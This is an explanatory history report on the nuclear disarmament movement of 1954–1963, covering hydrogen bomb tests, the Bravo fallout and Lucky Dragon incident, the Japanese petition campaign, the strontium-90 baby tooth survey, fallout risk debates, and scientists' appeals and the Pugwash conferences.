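# The nuclear disarmament movement of the 1950s and 1960s: public opinion, political effect and the lessons later risk campaigns drew from it

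## What was the nuclear disarmament movement?

The nuclear disarmament movement was a loose collection of groups, scientists and private citizens who campaigned against nuclear weapons and nuclear tests from 1945 onwards. It had no headquarters or common programme, and its strength rose and fell with events. This report covers the wave of activity that began in 1954, after an American hydrogen bomb test showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive ash, and faded after 1963, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty. The treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but it still allowed underground tests and took no warheads out of service.

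### Bombs, tests and fallout

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms such as uranium or plutonium. In a hydrogen, or thermonuclear, bomb, the heat and pressure of a fission explosion force hydrogen atoms to fuse, which releases far more energy. Designers can make such a bomb very powerful by adding fusion fuel. A bomb's yield, the energy it releases, is usually measured in kilotons or megatons, equal to a thousand and a million tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb yielded 15 kilotons and the Nagasaki bomb 21, according to the US Department of Energy's *Proposed Declassification of the Yields of Retired Nuclear Weapons* (2000). The 1954 test that hit the fishing boat, code-named Bravo, yielded 15 megatons, about a thousand times as much as the Hiroshima bomb.

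Nuclear weapons arrived during the Cold War, the rivalry between the United States and its allies and the Soviet Union and its allies that lasted from the late 1940s to about 1990. The United States was the only country with the bomb for four years, until the first Soviet test in August 1949. By 1953 both countries had developed hydrogen bombs (Vaynman and Williams, 2005, *Nuclear Numbers, Then and Now*). Britain tested its first atomic bomb in 1952 and its first hydrogen bomb in 1957. France followed with an atomic test in 1960 and China in 1964. For most of the period, only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had nuclear weapons, and they conducted the test-ban talks.

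Governments tested nuclear weapons because an explosion was the surest way to find out whether a new warhead design worked. They also used tests to measure what blast, heat and radiation did to ships, buildings and equipment. These two purposes account for the overwhelming majority of all nuclear tests, according to *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, a count by the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group. A test also showed rivals that the weapon worked. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a set of declassified documents, describes in its introduction how Lewis Strauss, who chaired the agency in charge of the American bomb programme, and senior Pentagon officials argued that the country needed tests to stay ahead of the Soviet Union. Between 1953 and 1958 the three nuclear powers set off 231 explosions in the atmosphere.

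Fallout is radioactive material that a nuclear explosion throws into the air and that later settles on land, water and food. The heavier particles come down near the test site within hours or days. The finest can circle the globe before rain brings them down, so tests in Nevada, Siberia or the Pacific exposed people who lived far away. The public worried most about strontium-90, which the body stores in bones and teeth much as it does calcium.

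### Terms of the argument

Disarmament means getting rid of weapons, while arms control means agreed limits on weapons or tests, which may leave every existing weapon in place. Campaigners often wanted both and did not always distinguish between the terms, but the difference matters in judging what they achieved, because a government can sign an arms control treaty and still build more warheads.

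A disarmament step is unilateral if one side takes it alone and bilateral if both sides agree to it. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament wanted Britain to give up its bombs unilaterally, whatever Washington and Moscow did. Most American campaigners asked for a test ban that both superpowers would sign, though Britain also took part in the talks. Unilateral steps can also serve as diplomatic moves. At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of tests, announced that it would stop testing unilaterally, and Burr and Montford describe the heavy political pressure this put on the United States to respond.

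The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958. This moratorium lasted until 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing. No treaty bound the three governments to it, and no international inspectors checked on them.

A comprehensive test ban would forbid all nuclear explosions, including those underground, while a limited ban, such as the 1963 treaty, forbids only some. Negotiators finished a comprehensive treaty in 1996. The United States has signed but not ratified it, and it was still not in force by late 2025.

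Much of the difference between the two kinds of ban lies in verification, the means of checking that the other side keeps an agreement. Explosions in the open air are easy to detect. Five days after the first Soviet test, an American aircraft collected radioactive debris from it in the upper atmosphere, according to a chronology in Scientific American. Most of the debris from an underground explosion stays buried, and the explosion shakes the ground much as a small earthquake does. To tell the two apart, American officials wanted the right to send inspectors to the site, but Soviet leaders thought the inspectors would be spies. Leaving underground tests out of the treaty removed the need for inspections, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains, and so ended the dispute over them.

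### Three waves of activism

Historians usually divide the movement into three surges. The first ran from 1945 to about 1947. Scientists who had built the atomic bomb founded what became the Federation of American Scientists, which had about 3,000 members at its height. Together with pacifists and advocates of world government, they called for international control of the bomb, but they soon lost support because of the Cold War.

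The second wave, from 1954 to 1963, grew out of alarm at hydrogen bomb tests. The third came in the early 1980s, in response to new American and Soviet missiles in Europe and to the Reagan administration's arms build-up and talk of nuclear war. In *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*, Wittner (2013) describes each wave as larger than the one before. He has written more about the movement than any other historian and is also one of its warmest admirers.

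Scientists remained prominent in the movement's second wave, but students and women's groups did far more than they had in the first wave in the 1940s, according to the encyclopedia article *Nuclear Protest Movements*. The article also distinguishes the independent groups from a Communist-led peace campaign that attacked Western nuclear policy but not Soviet policy. Officials and much of the public often confused the two in the early Cold War, which hurt the independent groups.

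The names that recur in the history of the second wave are these:

- SANE, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy: an American group that the magazine editor Norman Cousins and other critics of testing formed in 1957, with about 25,000 members.
- Women Strike for Peace: an American women's network, begun in 1961, that picketed and lobbied for a test ban.
- The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND): the main British group, which became known for its Easter marches between London and the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston.
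- The Japanese councils: Gensuikyo, a national council against atomic and hydrogen bombs that grew out of the outcry over the fishing boat, and Gensuikin, which later split from it.
- The Pugwash conferences: private meetings, from 1957, of scientists from both Cold War camps, which took their name from the Canadian village that hosted the first.
- The US Atomic Energy Commission: the government agency that ran the American weapons programme, and the movement's chief opponent in the argument about fallout, since it denied that the tests harmed health.

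### Timeline, 1945 to 1963

Most of the dates below appear in the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline*. The treaty's ratification dates come from Kimball and Boese's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*, and the date Soviet testing resumed comes from Burr and Montford.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July 1945 | The United States explodes the first atomic bomb in New Mexico. On 6 and 9 August it bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki. |
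| 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb. |
| 3 October 1952 | Britain tests its first atomic bomb. Four weeks later the United States tests the first hydrogen bomb. |
| 1 March 1954 | The Bravo test contaminates the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat (some American documents use Greenwich time and give 28 February). In April the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposes a "standstill" on testing. |
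| July 1955 | Bertrand Russell publishes an appeal, which Albert Einstein signed shortly before his death, warning governments of nuclear annihilation. |
| 1957 | Scientists hold the first Pugwash conference, and critics of testing found SANE. |
| 31 March 1958 | The Soviet Union announces a unilateral halt to its tests. Days later the first big march to Aldermaston sets out from London. |
| 31 October 1958 | American, British and Soviet negotiators open test-ban talks in Geneva, and the moratorium begins. |
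| 13 February 1960 | France, which is outside the talks, tests its first atomic bomb. |
| 1 May 1960 | Soviet forces shoot down an American U-2 spy plane, which wrecks a summit that might have agreed a ban. |
| 1 September 1961 | The Soviet Union resumes testing. The United States follows two weeks later. |
| 1 November 1961 | Women in cities across the United States strike for a day against nuclear tests, the start of Women Strike for Peace. |
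| October 1962 | The Cuban missile crisis brings the superpowers close to war. |
| 5 August 1963 | The three governments sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty in Moscow. The US Senate approves it on 24 September by 80 votes to 19, and it takes effect on 10 October. |

### The puzzle

The arsenals grew rapidly over those same years. The United States had 1,703 warheads in 1954, according to the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993), and 28,133 in 1963, according to the department's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). Even after the treaty was signed, the American total kept rising until 1967, when it reached 31,255. Soviet numbers are outside estimates because Moscow published very little, but *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table from the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP India,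 lists 150 warheads in 1954 and 4,238 in 1963. The world total peaked in 1986 at more than 70,000 warheads, by the estimate of Kristensen and Norris in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (2013).

Testing continued as well. The Arms Control Association counts 55 tests worldwide in 1957, more than in any earlier year. The nuclear states carried out more than 55 in every year from 1964 to 1970, with the treaty in force. Nearly all of these later tests were underground, where they spread much less fallout. Burr and Montford judge that the treaty helped the superpowers develop weapons by making underground testing routine.

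The movement asked for disarmament and got a partial ban on nuclear tests, but some groups came closer to their goals than others. SANE and Women Strike for Peace campaigned first of all for a test ban, as a step towards disarmament, and they got most of that ban. CND's central demand was that Britain give up its nuclear weapons, but Britain kept them.

The rest of the gap has to do with why the arsenals grew. *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013) gives three causes on the American side: the army, navy and air force competed for nuclear roles; officials believed better weapons would bring security; and they understood deterrence (preventing an attack by threatening retaliation) to require huge forces at constant readiness. In 1956 and 1957 one army general told Congress that the army alone needed 151,000 nuclear weapons. Ending fallout removed none of these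 causes. Even the search for better weapons, which depended on tests, could continue underground.

A partial test ban looks meagre beside the movement's own demand for disarmament. A more interesting comparison is with what governments would have done if nobody had protested, but the evidence for that is indirect and depends on how much weight one gives to what officials said in private. Wittner thinks the private record shows leaders giving way to public opinion against their own wishes, and he credits the movement with the moratorium, the treaty and even the fact that no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The historian David Patterson and the retired arms negotiator Stan Riveles, who commented on his work at a public event, accepted that the movement had influence but would not go so far. In the summary of their remarks in the Wilson Center's *Confronting the Bomb*,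 Patterson calls the movement one of several important factors, and Riveles, who had dealt with campaigners daily as an official, says that policymakers had wide room for manoeuvre and were busy shaping public opinion themselves.

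## How did radioactive fallout become a public issue?

The nuclear powers had been exploding bombs in the open air for almost nine years before most people heard of fallout. A few public figures raised the matter early, including Eleanor Roosevelt, the former First Lady, who discussed the bomb in her newspaper column and on radio and television. *A Voice of Conscience* (Fazzi, 2015) credits her with helping Americans to understand fallout between 1950 and 1954. The wider public took notice after the Bravo test of 1 March 1954, when radioactive ash fell on several hundred islanders and a fishing boat carrying tuna.

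### The Bravo test

Bravo's designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* attributes the error to their underestimating how much a new solid fuel, lithium deuteride, would add to the explosion. They had expected only one form of lithium, which made up 40 per cent of the total, to produce fusion fuel, but the rest did too.

The bomb's yield explains only part of the contamination. The bomb stood on a coral reef at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, which the United States governed under a United Nations trusteeship, and its fireball touched the ground. According to *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), a history for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the fireball sucked up about ten million tons of pulverised coral coated with radioactive material, and much of this debris soon fell back to earth. American officials at the time blamed a shift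 in the wind, which Kunkle and Ristvet dismiss as legend. They write that nobody moved the islanders beforehand because the planners relied on a 1952 hydrogen bomb test that had produced little local fallout.

Ash reached Rongelap, an inhabited atoll 110 miles away, within hours. American forces took two days to evacuate the people there. They moved 236 islanders in all, along with 28 American servicemen, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), a collection of declassified documents with commentary. Kunkle and Ristvet count about 665 people who received too much radiation. Most of the difference is the population of Ailuk atoll, which the Americans did not evacuate.

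The fishing boat *Lucky Dragon* was 14 miles outside the "Danger Area" that the US Navy had marked on its charts. The navy had drawn that area to keep foreign observers away and had not based its size on health risks. The 23 crewmen had no warning of the hydrogen bomb test, and American radar and spotter planes missed them. They were already ill when they reached the port of Yaizu on 14 March, and two days later the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* broke the story. Later research put their exposure at 290 roentgens of radiation, while the US Atomic Energy Commission's limit for its own staff was 3.9. Aikichi Kuboyama, the radio operator, died in September at 40. The National Security Archive gives the cause as liver disease that radiation may have aggravated. Many Japanese regarded him as the first person killed by a hydrogen bomb.

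### A petition from the fish market

The Japanese press treated the crew's illness as the country's third nuclear disaster, after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Inspectors found radioactivity in the catches of 856 boats, and the fish trade threw away 485.7 tonnes of tuna, according to Suginami City's history, *原水爆禁止署名運動* ("The signature campaign to ban atomic and hydrogen bombs"). Newspapers wrote of "ashes of death" and "atomic tuna", and customers stopped buying fish.

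About 500 fishmongers and sushi dealers met at Tokyo's Tsukiji market, demanded compensation for their losses and started collecting signatures against nuclear weapons a month before the petition campaign began in Suginami, a residential ward of the city. Nishimoto (1995), in *The Early Days of the Campaign Against Atomic and Hydrogen Bombs*, calls the popular account that Suginami housewives began the petition historical lore. Kenichi Sugawara, a Suginami fishmonger who had organised workers before the war, chaired the Tsukiji meeting. On 16 April Sugawara's wife, Tomiko, appealed for help at a women's gathering in the ward's community centre, and the next day the ward assembly voted unanimously for a ban on hydrogen bomb tests. Twenty-seven local groups formed a council in May under the centre's director, the international lawyer Kaoru Yasui.

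The housewives collected many of the signatures from then on. Yasui reported in June that women had gathered about 170,000 of the first 260,000 by going door to door and standing outside railway stations. By July the ward had 273,916 signatures, equal to about 70% of its population. Some people must have signed because a neighbour asked them at the door, but few petitions have reached so large a share of a community.

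Yasui worked to keep party politics out of the campaign. He would not call it part of the "peace movement", a phrase that many Japanese linked with resistance to the American occupation, which had ended in 1952. A conservative member of the ward assembly and the head of a parents' association joined alongside trade unionists. Sugawara recalled that the fishmongers had stood together to protect their livelihoods, whatever their party, and that the campaign spread quickly because it was not simply directed against America.

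Sources give different national signature totals, mostly because they stop counting at different dates. The campaign had 14 million signatures just after Kuboyama's death, according to *Drawing A Line Between Peaceful and Military Uses of Nuclear Power* (2012), a study of the Japanese press, and 20 million by December 1954. By September 1955 it had 32,590,907, more than a third of Japan's population. Late returns raised the total to 33,556,308 by August 1956, according to Yasui's report to that year's world conference, which the organisers printed in *Getting Together To Work For Peace*. Some accounts add a worldwide total of 600 or 700 million, but those signatures came from a parallel appeal by the World Peace Council, a Communist-led body.

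The Japanese government changed its position a little during these months. On 9 April 1954 the foreign minister, Katsuo Okazaki, said in a speech attended by the American ambassador that Japan did not intend to ask for an end to the tests, which he called indispensable to the security of the democratic nations. By October the foreign ministry was asking Washington to move the tests as far away as possible or, failing that, to make them smaller. The fishing industry's losses would have pushed the government that way in any case, so the petition was only partly responsible for the change.

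### Whose suffering drew attention

The Marshall Islanders, who lived closest to the test, petitioned the United Nations on 20 April 1954. They asked the United States to stop testing in the area or, if it would not, to take every precaution, teach them safety measures and pay for their losses. The United States replied that the suggestions were reasonable but that the islanders had no medical reason to expect permanent effects on their health. Kunkle and Ristvet, who doubt some of the claims about thyroid disease on the islands, still conclude that the people of Rongelap, "especially the children, have suffered medically" from the fallout.

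Compensation followed the same pattern. The United States gave Kuboyama's widow a million yen, about $2,800, and in January 1955 it paid Japan $2 million for the damage from Bravo and other tests. The islanders Bravo had exposed received nothing until the mid-1960s. The people of Rongelap went home in 1957 to an atoll that was still seriously contaminated, and in 1985 more than 300 of them left aboard a Greenpeace ship. Japan was a sovereign ally with a free press, a parliamentary opposition and its own radiation scientists. The islanders had none of these, and the United States governed them as well as having contaminated their atolls.

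Many Japanese victims got little notice. The *Lucky Dragon* became famous, but fallout contaminated many other tuna boats, and the mainstream anti-nuclear movement overlooked their crews, according to the chapter *Tuna Fisheries and Thermonuclear Tests, 1954–1963*. Survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki were also on the margins at first. Heiichi Fujii, a Hiroshima timber merchant who helped to organise the first World Conference against Atomic and Hydrogen Bombs in August 1955, told Nishimoto that a member of the local committee had wanted to leave survivors out in case they made a fuss, but Fujii had them included. Mizukawa (2025), in *Documenting Hiroshima 80 years after A-bombing*, dates a profound change in attitudes to their speeches at the conference. Survivors founded a national organisation in 1956.

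### Reassurance and secrecy

Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, gave the American government's answer at a press conference on 31 March 1954. He said that the only contaminated fish had been in the open hold of the Japanese boat, and that the boat had been well within the danger zone. Both claims were wrong. He also said that a hydrogen bomb could be made large enough to "take out a city", which alarmed people who had previously worried only about contaminated fish.

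Japanese scientists were meanwhile trying to find out what the crew had breathed and swallowed. The Americans would not tell them what the ash contained, because its composition could reveal the bomb's design. According to *How Japanese scientists confronted the U.S. and Japanese governments* (Okuaki, 2019), a team at Tokyo University worked day and night on samples from the boat and identified 27 radioactive substances within a month. In the summer a government-funded research ship, the *Shunkotsu Maru*, spent 51 days surveying the ocean around Bikini. Its scientists established that the contamination was real and widespread, and they came home to a heroes' welcome.

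American officials were also acting as though the fish might be dangerous. The US embassy had warned Japan not to export contaminated tuna, and a member of the commission ordered thorough checks on frozen fish bound for American shops. Okuaki reports that this outraged people in Japan, who saw inspectors at the docks while hearing public denials of the danger.

Historians differ over how deliberate the deception was. Toshihiro Higuchi, whose *Political Fallout* (2020) is a history of weapons testing, thinks the commission knew there was a risk but was not hiding a discovery. In Okuaki's summary of his research, officials had too little data to know whether the sea was safe and declared it safe for political reasons. Boyer (1998), in *Fallout*, a collection of essays on American nuclear culture, is harsher and writes of a "disinformation campaign by federal officials". The declassified record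 contains support for both views. Strauss's early statements fit Higuchi's reading, but by the summer officials were withholding findings. In May 1954 the commission asked the congressional committee that oversaw it to keep quiet about a worrying medical report on the crew, since publicity would have "unfavorable repercussions". In July the State Department learned that a West Coast cannery had found three radioactive tuna from Japan, and it chose not to tell even its own embassy in Tokyo.

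In February 1955 the commission tried to calm public fears by publishing a report on the effects of large explosions. In it, the commission identified iodine-131 and strontium-90 as the most hazardous substances in fallout and assured Americans that the tests posed little danger. The report appeared just as a new series of tests was beginning in Nevada, and it added to the controversy over fallout.

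### Strontium-90 and baby teeth

Strontium-90 from fallout worried people because it is chemically similar to calcium and so gets into food. It falls with the rain, grass takes it up from the soil, and cows that eat the grass pass it into their milk. Milk supplied about half of the strontium-90 in the human diet, according to the Committee for Nuclear Information's *Baby Tooth Survey original booklet*. Children were the most exposed because they drank a lot of milk and were building new bone. Strontium-90 stays in the skeleton for years and keeps giving off radiation, since its half-life is nearly three decades. Parents in Ohio could do little about bomb tests in the Pacific, but the tests concerned them because they bought milk for their families.

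In April 1958, scientists and other citizens in St. Louis, Missouri, formed the Committee for Nuclear Information. That December they began collecting baby teeth. A baby tooth forms before birth and in the first year or so of life, and unlike bone it is not constantly rebuilt, so it keeps a record of the strontium-90 that reached the child at that time. Because the tooth falls out naturally six or seven years later, the researchers could measure what children had absorbed without needing bones from the dead.

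Parents sent in the teeth with a form about the child, and each donor received a button printed with "I Gave My Tooth to Science". The physician Louise Reiss directed the project, and the dental school at Washington University in St. Louis did the laboratory work. According to Washington University, the survey catalogued almost 15,000 teeth in its first year and almost 300,000 by the time it ended in 1970. Groups in New York, the Gulf Coast states, Canada and Germany copied it.

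Strontium-90 levels in children's teeth were about a hundred times higher for those born in 1965 than for those born in 1945, and they rose and fell with the pace of nuclear testing. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland* gives a fiftyfold rise between births in 1950 and births in 1963. The figures are compatible because some fallout was already in the food supply by 1950. St. Louis children had more strontium-90 in their teeth than children in most of the other places studied in the United States and Canada.

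Later retellings of the survey tend to skip two limits. It measured exposure but never followed the children to see whether they fell ill, as the UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity* points out. Its results also came years after the exposure. A child born in 1963 would not start losing baby teeth until about 1969, so the fiftyfold figure cannot have influenced the Limited Test Ban Treaty. The results available before the treaty came mainly from children born in the early and middle 1950s, whose levels were rising but still far below the peak. Before 1963 the survey probably mattered more for its method, which brought thousands of families into the argument about testing, than for its findings.

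### How many people would fallout harm?

On 20 February 1958 the San Francisco television station KQED broadcast a debate between Edward Teller, a physicist who had championed the hydrogen bomb, and Linus Pauling, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who had begun collecting scientists' signatures against nuclear testing the year before. Teller and his colleague Albert Latter had written that worldwide fallout was as dangerous as "being one ounce overweight" and that a luminous wristwatch could give its wearer far more radiation, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The First Debate Over Downwinders*. Pauling called their article "an apology for evil".

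Much of the quarrel came from describing the same small risk in different ways. Two estimates from the period are enough for a rough sum. In 1956 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that, if testing went on at its recent pace, fallout would give the average American about 0.1 roentgen over thirty years, against about 4 from natural sources. In 1957 the geneticist Edward Lewis, working from atomic bomb survivors and patients who had received heavy doses of X-rays, estimated that each rad of radiation (for this purpose, about the same as a roentgen) gave a person a two-in-a-million chance of developing leukaemia in each later year. Multiplying them gives

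0.1 × 0.000002 = 0.0000002,

or one chance in five million a year.

Leukaemia already killed about one American in 15,000 each year, so on these figures fallout raised an individual's risk by roughly 0.3 per cent. Teller emphasised this small increase, while Pauling emphasised the total number of cases. One in five million of the roughly 170 million Americans is 34 cases a year, and if all 2.8 billion people in the world received the American dose, there would be 560. Pauling's own totals were much higher because he added other cancers and the genetic defects that radiation might cause in later generations.

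The multiplication assumes that harm is proportional to dose even at the lowest doses, so that a thousandth of the dose does a thousandth of the harm. Scientists now call this the linear no-threshold model. The alternative is that there is a threshold dose below which the body repairs the damage and nobody falls ill. In that case 0.1 roentgen might harm no one, and Pauling's totals would fall to zero. Willard Libby, a chemist on the Atomic Energy Commission, must have had something like a threshold in mind when he claimed that fallout could increase 15,000 times without hazard. Teller and Latter even suggested that small doses might be helpful.

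Counting patients could not settle the matter. About 11,000 Americans died of leukaemia each year, and a total that size varies by about a hundred through chance alone, which would hide 34 extra cases. Teller could therefore say truthfully in the debate that the danger had not been proved, but this was weak evidence of safety, because such a small effect was almost impossible to prove.

The wristwatch comparison is weak for a different reason, because people choose to wear a watch and can take it off, while parents in 1958 had no say in whether strontium-90 got into their children's milk. Teller's last argument was that, whatever harm testing did, it was small beside that of a nuclear war, which testing helped to prevent. The philosopher Sidney Hook, who took his side, called the effects of fallout part of "the tragic costs of freedom". According to Arms Control Wonk, this argument won the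 debate, though Pauling was right about the harm to health.

Later official estimates were closer to Pauling's way of counting. A 2005 study by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Cancer Institute, two US government health agencies, estimated that fallout from all countries' tests would eventually cause about 11,000 extra cancer deaths among Americans alive between 1951 and 2000. Tens of millions of those Americans would die of cancer anyway, so Teller was right that the added risk to each was slight. The estimate depends on the proportional model, and no one can identify which cancer deaths fallout caused.

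Iodine-131, which had played little part in the television argument, caused the largest number of cases. It loses half its radioactivity in eight days, but it passes quickly into fresh milk and collects in the thyroid gland. Children receive a concentrated dose because their thyroids are small. The National Cancer Institute's central estimate is that iodine-131 from the Nevada tests alone would cause about 49,000 thyroid cancers, most of them curable, with a range from 11,300 to 212,000. Families near the test site and far downwind could have avoided much of that dose by switching to powdered or stored milk for a few weeks after each explosion. The Atomic Energy Commission did not advise them to, although it had listed iodine-131 among the main hazards in 1955.

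## What did scientists' petitions and meetings achieve?

A few Manhattan Project scientists tried to influence how the first atomic bombs were used. In June 1945 seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the German refugee physicist James Franck, sent the War Department what is now called the Franck Report. They predicted that a surprise attack on Japan would make a nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union inevitable, and they proposed first showing the bomb to representatives of the new United Nations. Officials asked four senior physicists whether a demonstration could work as well as bombing cities, and the four replied that they could propose "no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". In *Not just Oppenheimer*, von Hippel (2024) notes that this exchange ignored Franck's main point, which was what the Soviet Union would conclude from a secret attack.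 In July Leo Szilard, one of the seven, collected about 70 signatures on a petition, which President Truman never saw, asking him not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them.

After the war the younger scientists took their case to Congress and did better. The War Department backed a bill that the scientists feared would put even university research under military secrecy. The Federation of American Scientists opened a small volunteer office in Washington, and its members briefed congressmen and reporters, who were eager to meet them. In 1946 Congress set aside the army's bill and created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. This was the scientists' clearest legislative victory of the period, but the commission later ran the nuclear tests and denied that fallout was dangerous.

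Most of them cared more about international control, which they failed to achieve. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority take charge of all dangerous nuclear work, with inspectors and with penalties that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was running. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not surrender its veto, and by the end of the year the Baruch Plan had effectively failed.

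When hydrogen bomb tests revived the issue in 1954, scientists could use their public authority to tell voters and newspapers what the weapons would do, hoping that this would put pressure on governments. They could also press their views privately, through advisory committees and contacts with colleagues in the other bloc.

### Three public appeals

The philosopher and mathematician Bertrand Russell released the Russell-Einstein Manifesto in London on 9 July 1955. Eleven people signed it, all but one of them past or future Nobel laureates. The Polish physicist Leopold Infeld was the only signer from a Communist country, but the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who had worked closely with Russell on the text, headed a Communist-led federation of scientific workers. The signers called on governments to admit publicly that a world war could not serve their purposes and to settle their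 disputes peacefully, and asked scientists from all countries to meet and assess the danger.

Newspapers around the world reported the manifesto, but no government is known to have changed its policy in response. Its practical result was the conference it called for, which took two years to arrange. According to *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018), Russell insisted that the conference have no tie to Joliot-Curie's federation, because any hint of leftism would have discredited it.

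On 12 April 1957, eighteen West German physicists issued the Göttingen statement to oppose their government's plan to acquire nuclear-capable weapons for its new army. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer had just described tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, as little more than a development of artillery. The physicists, who included Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, who had discovered fission, as well as Werner Heisenberg and Max Born, replied that a single tactical weapon could do about as much damage as the Hiroshima bomb. They thought a small country like West Germany would protect itself best by renouncing nuclear weapons of every kind, and they declared that none of them would help to make, test or use one. They did not deny that mutual fear of the hydrogen bomb was helping to keep the peace for the time being.

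Adenauer received five of the signers within a week. The communiqué after the meeting repeated West Germany's 1954 promise to its allies not to build nuclear weapons. The physicists failed to prevent the arming of German forces with American weapons. Adenauer won an outright majority in the September election, and in March 1958 parliament voted to equip the army with systems that could carry American warheads, which stayed in American custody. The physicists' threat to withhold their labour had little force because the government had no bomb programme for them to boycott.

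In May 1957 Linus Pauling, the chemist who debated Teller on television, began collecting signatures for a short appeal for an international agreement to stop testing nuclear bombs, as a first step towards general disarmament. Some 2,000 American scientists signed within two weeks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*. President Eisenhower said at a press conference that June that the scientists' protests looked like "almost an organized affair". In January 1958 Pauling gave the United Nations a petition with more than 9,000 names from over 40 countries, and the total later reached about 11,000.

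The test moratorium began that autumn. By then the Soviet Union had announced its own halt, and government experts from both blocs had met in Geneva to discuss how to detect tests, so it is hard to say how much Pauling's petition contributed. It had at least made it difficult for the Atomic Energy Commission to dismiss concern about fallout as the worry of a few cranks.

### What dissent cost

In 1960 the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee, which investigated Communist influence, subpoenaed Pauling to testify about the petition. Senator Thomas Dodd of Connecticut, who ran the hearings, wanted the names of people who had helped collect signatures. Pauling discussed the petition freely but refused to name them because he expected the subcommittee to pursue them next. He risked a citation for contempt of Congress and then jail, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Linus Carl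 Pauling* (1960). The subcommittee eventually dropped the matter. Magazines kept calling him a Communist sympathiser, and he sued several of them for libel with some success until a 1964 Supreme Court ruling made such cases very hard for public figures to win.

Pauling had a Nobel Prize in chemistry to protect him. In October 1963, on the day the Limited Test Ban Treaty took effect, the Norwegian Nobel Committee announced that he had won the Peace Prize as well. Less famous scientists were more exposed to political pressure, which had started long before fallout became an issue. In 1950 the British physicist Klaus Fuchs confessed to passing secrets to the Soviet Union from the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, where he had worked. After that, von Hippel writes, American nuclear scientists who favoured arms control agreements came under heavy surveillance. The FBI's files on the Federation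 of American Scientists grew while the organisation declined, and it did not recover until 1970. In 1954 the government withdrew the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, who had advised against building the hydrogen bomb.

Visa problems could keep foreign scientists from speaking in the United States. The French scientist Michel Magat missed a 1958 conference in Vermont because American officials delayed his visa until it was too late to travel. He suspected they did so because of his "pacifist activities", the reason they had refused him a visa in 1952.

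### Britain's Atomic Scientists' Association

Britain's Atomic Scientists' Association tried both to inform the public and to advise the government. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had left the wartime bomb project on moral grounds, helped found it in 1946. Its members included scientists from the government's nuclear programme as well as critics of the bomb, so it avoided taking political positions. Its best-known early project was an exhibition on atomic energy that toured the country by train.

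Fallout made this neutrality hard to maintain. Rotblat deduced from Japanese measurements of the ash on the *Lucky Dragon* that Bravo had a third stage after fission and fusion, in which fast neutrons split atoms in an outer layer of ordinary uranium. This stage cheaply added a great deal of energy and produced most of the radioactive debris, so the bomb was much dirtier than the Americans had said. The press took up his findings, which embarrassed the ministries the association hoped to advise. The British government was by then building its own hydrogen bomb and denying that fallout endangered health. The association dissolved in 1959, by which time Rotblat was running Pugwash.

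### Pugwash

The first Pugwash conference, in July 1957, brought together 22 scientists from ten countries, including the Soviet Union and China. They met at the Nova Scotia estate of Cyrus Eaton, an American steel magnate who funded the conference. The organisers invited people as individuals, not as government delegates, though Communist governments chose and supervised their own participants. Discussions were private, and the public saw only a statement of findings. By 1962 attendance had grown to 175.

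Nine of the first eleven Pugwash conferences dealt with some aspect of a test ban, mostly how to inspect one. The subject suited the participants because it was a political dispute with a large technical part. According to the historian Paul Rubinson's chapter in Kraft and Sachse's *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (2020), their conclusions reached Washington mainly through the President's Science Advisory Committee, which Eisenhower set up in 1957. Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer and committee member, attended the second conference in 1958 and told the committee and the president that a test ban would not endanger American security. George Kistiakowsky, who later became Eisenhower's science adviser, was less enthusiastic. In 1960 he told the head of the American group that he was "not at all sure about the value of these conferences".

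Scientists' access to the White House improved in 1961, when the new president, John F. Kennedy, made Wiesner his science adviser. Wiesner wrote in 1987 that his contacts with Soviet scientists had been very important in his work for a test ban. He was writing about 25 years after the events and had reason to think well of the meetings, but one of Kennedy's officials also remembered him as a driving force behind the negotiations.

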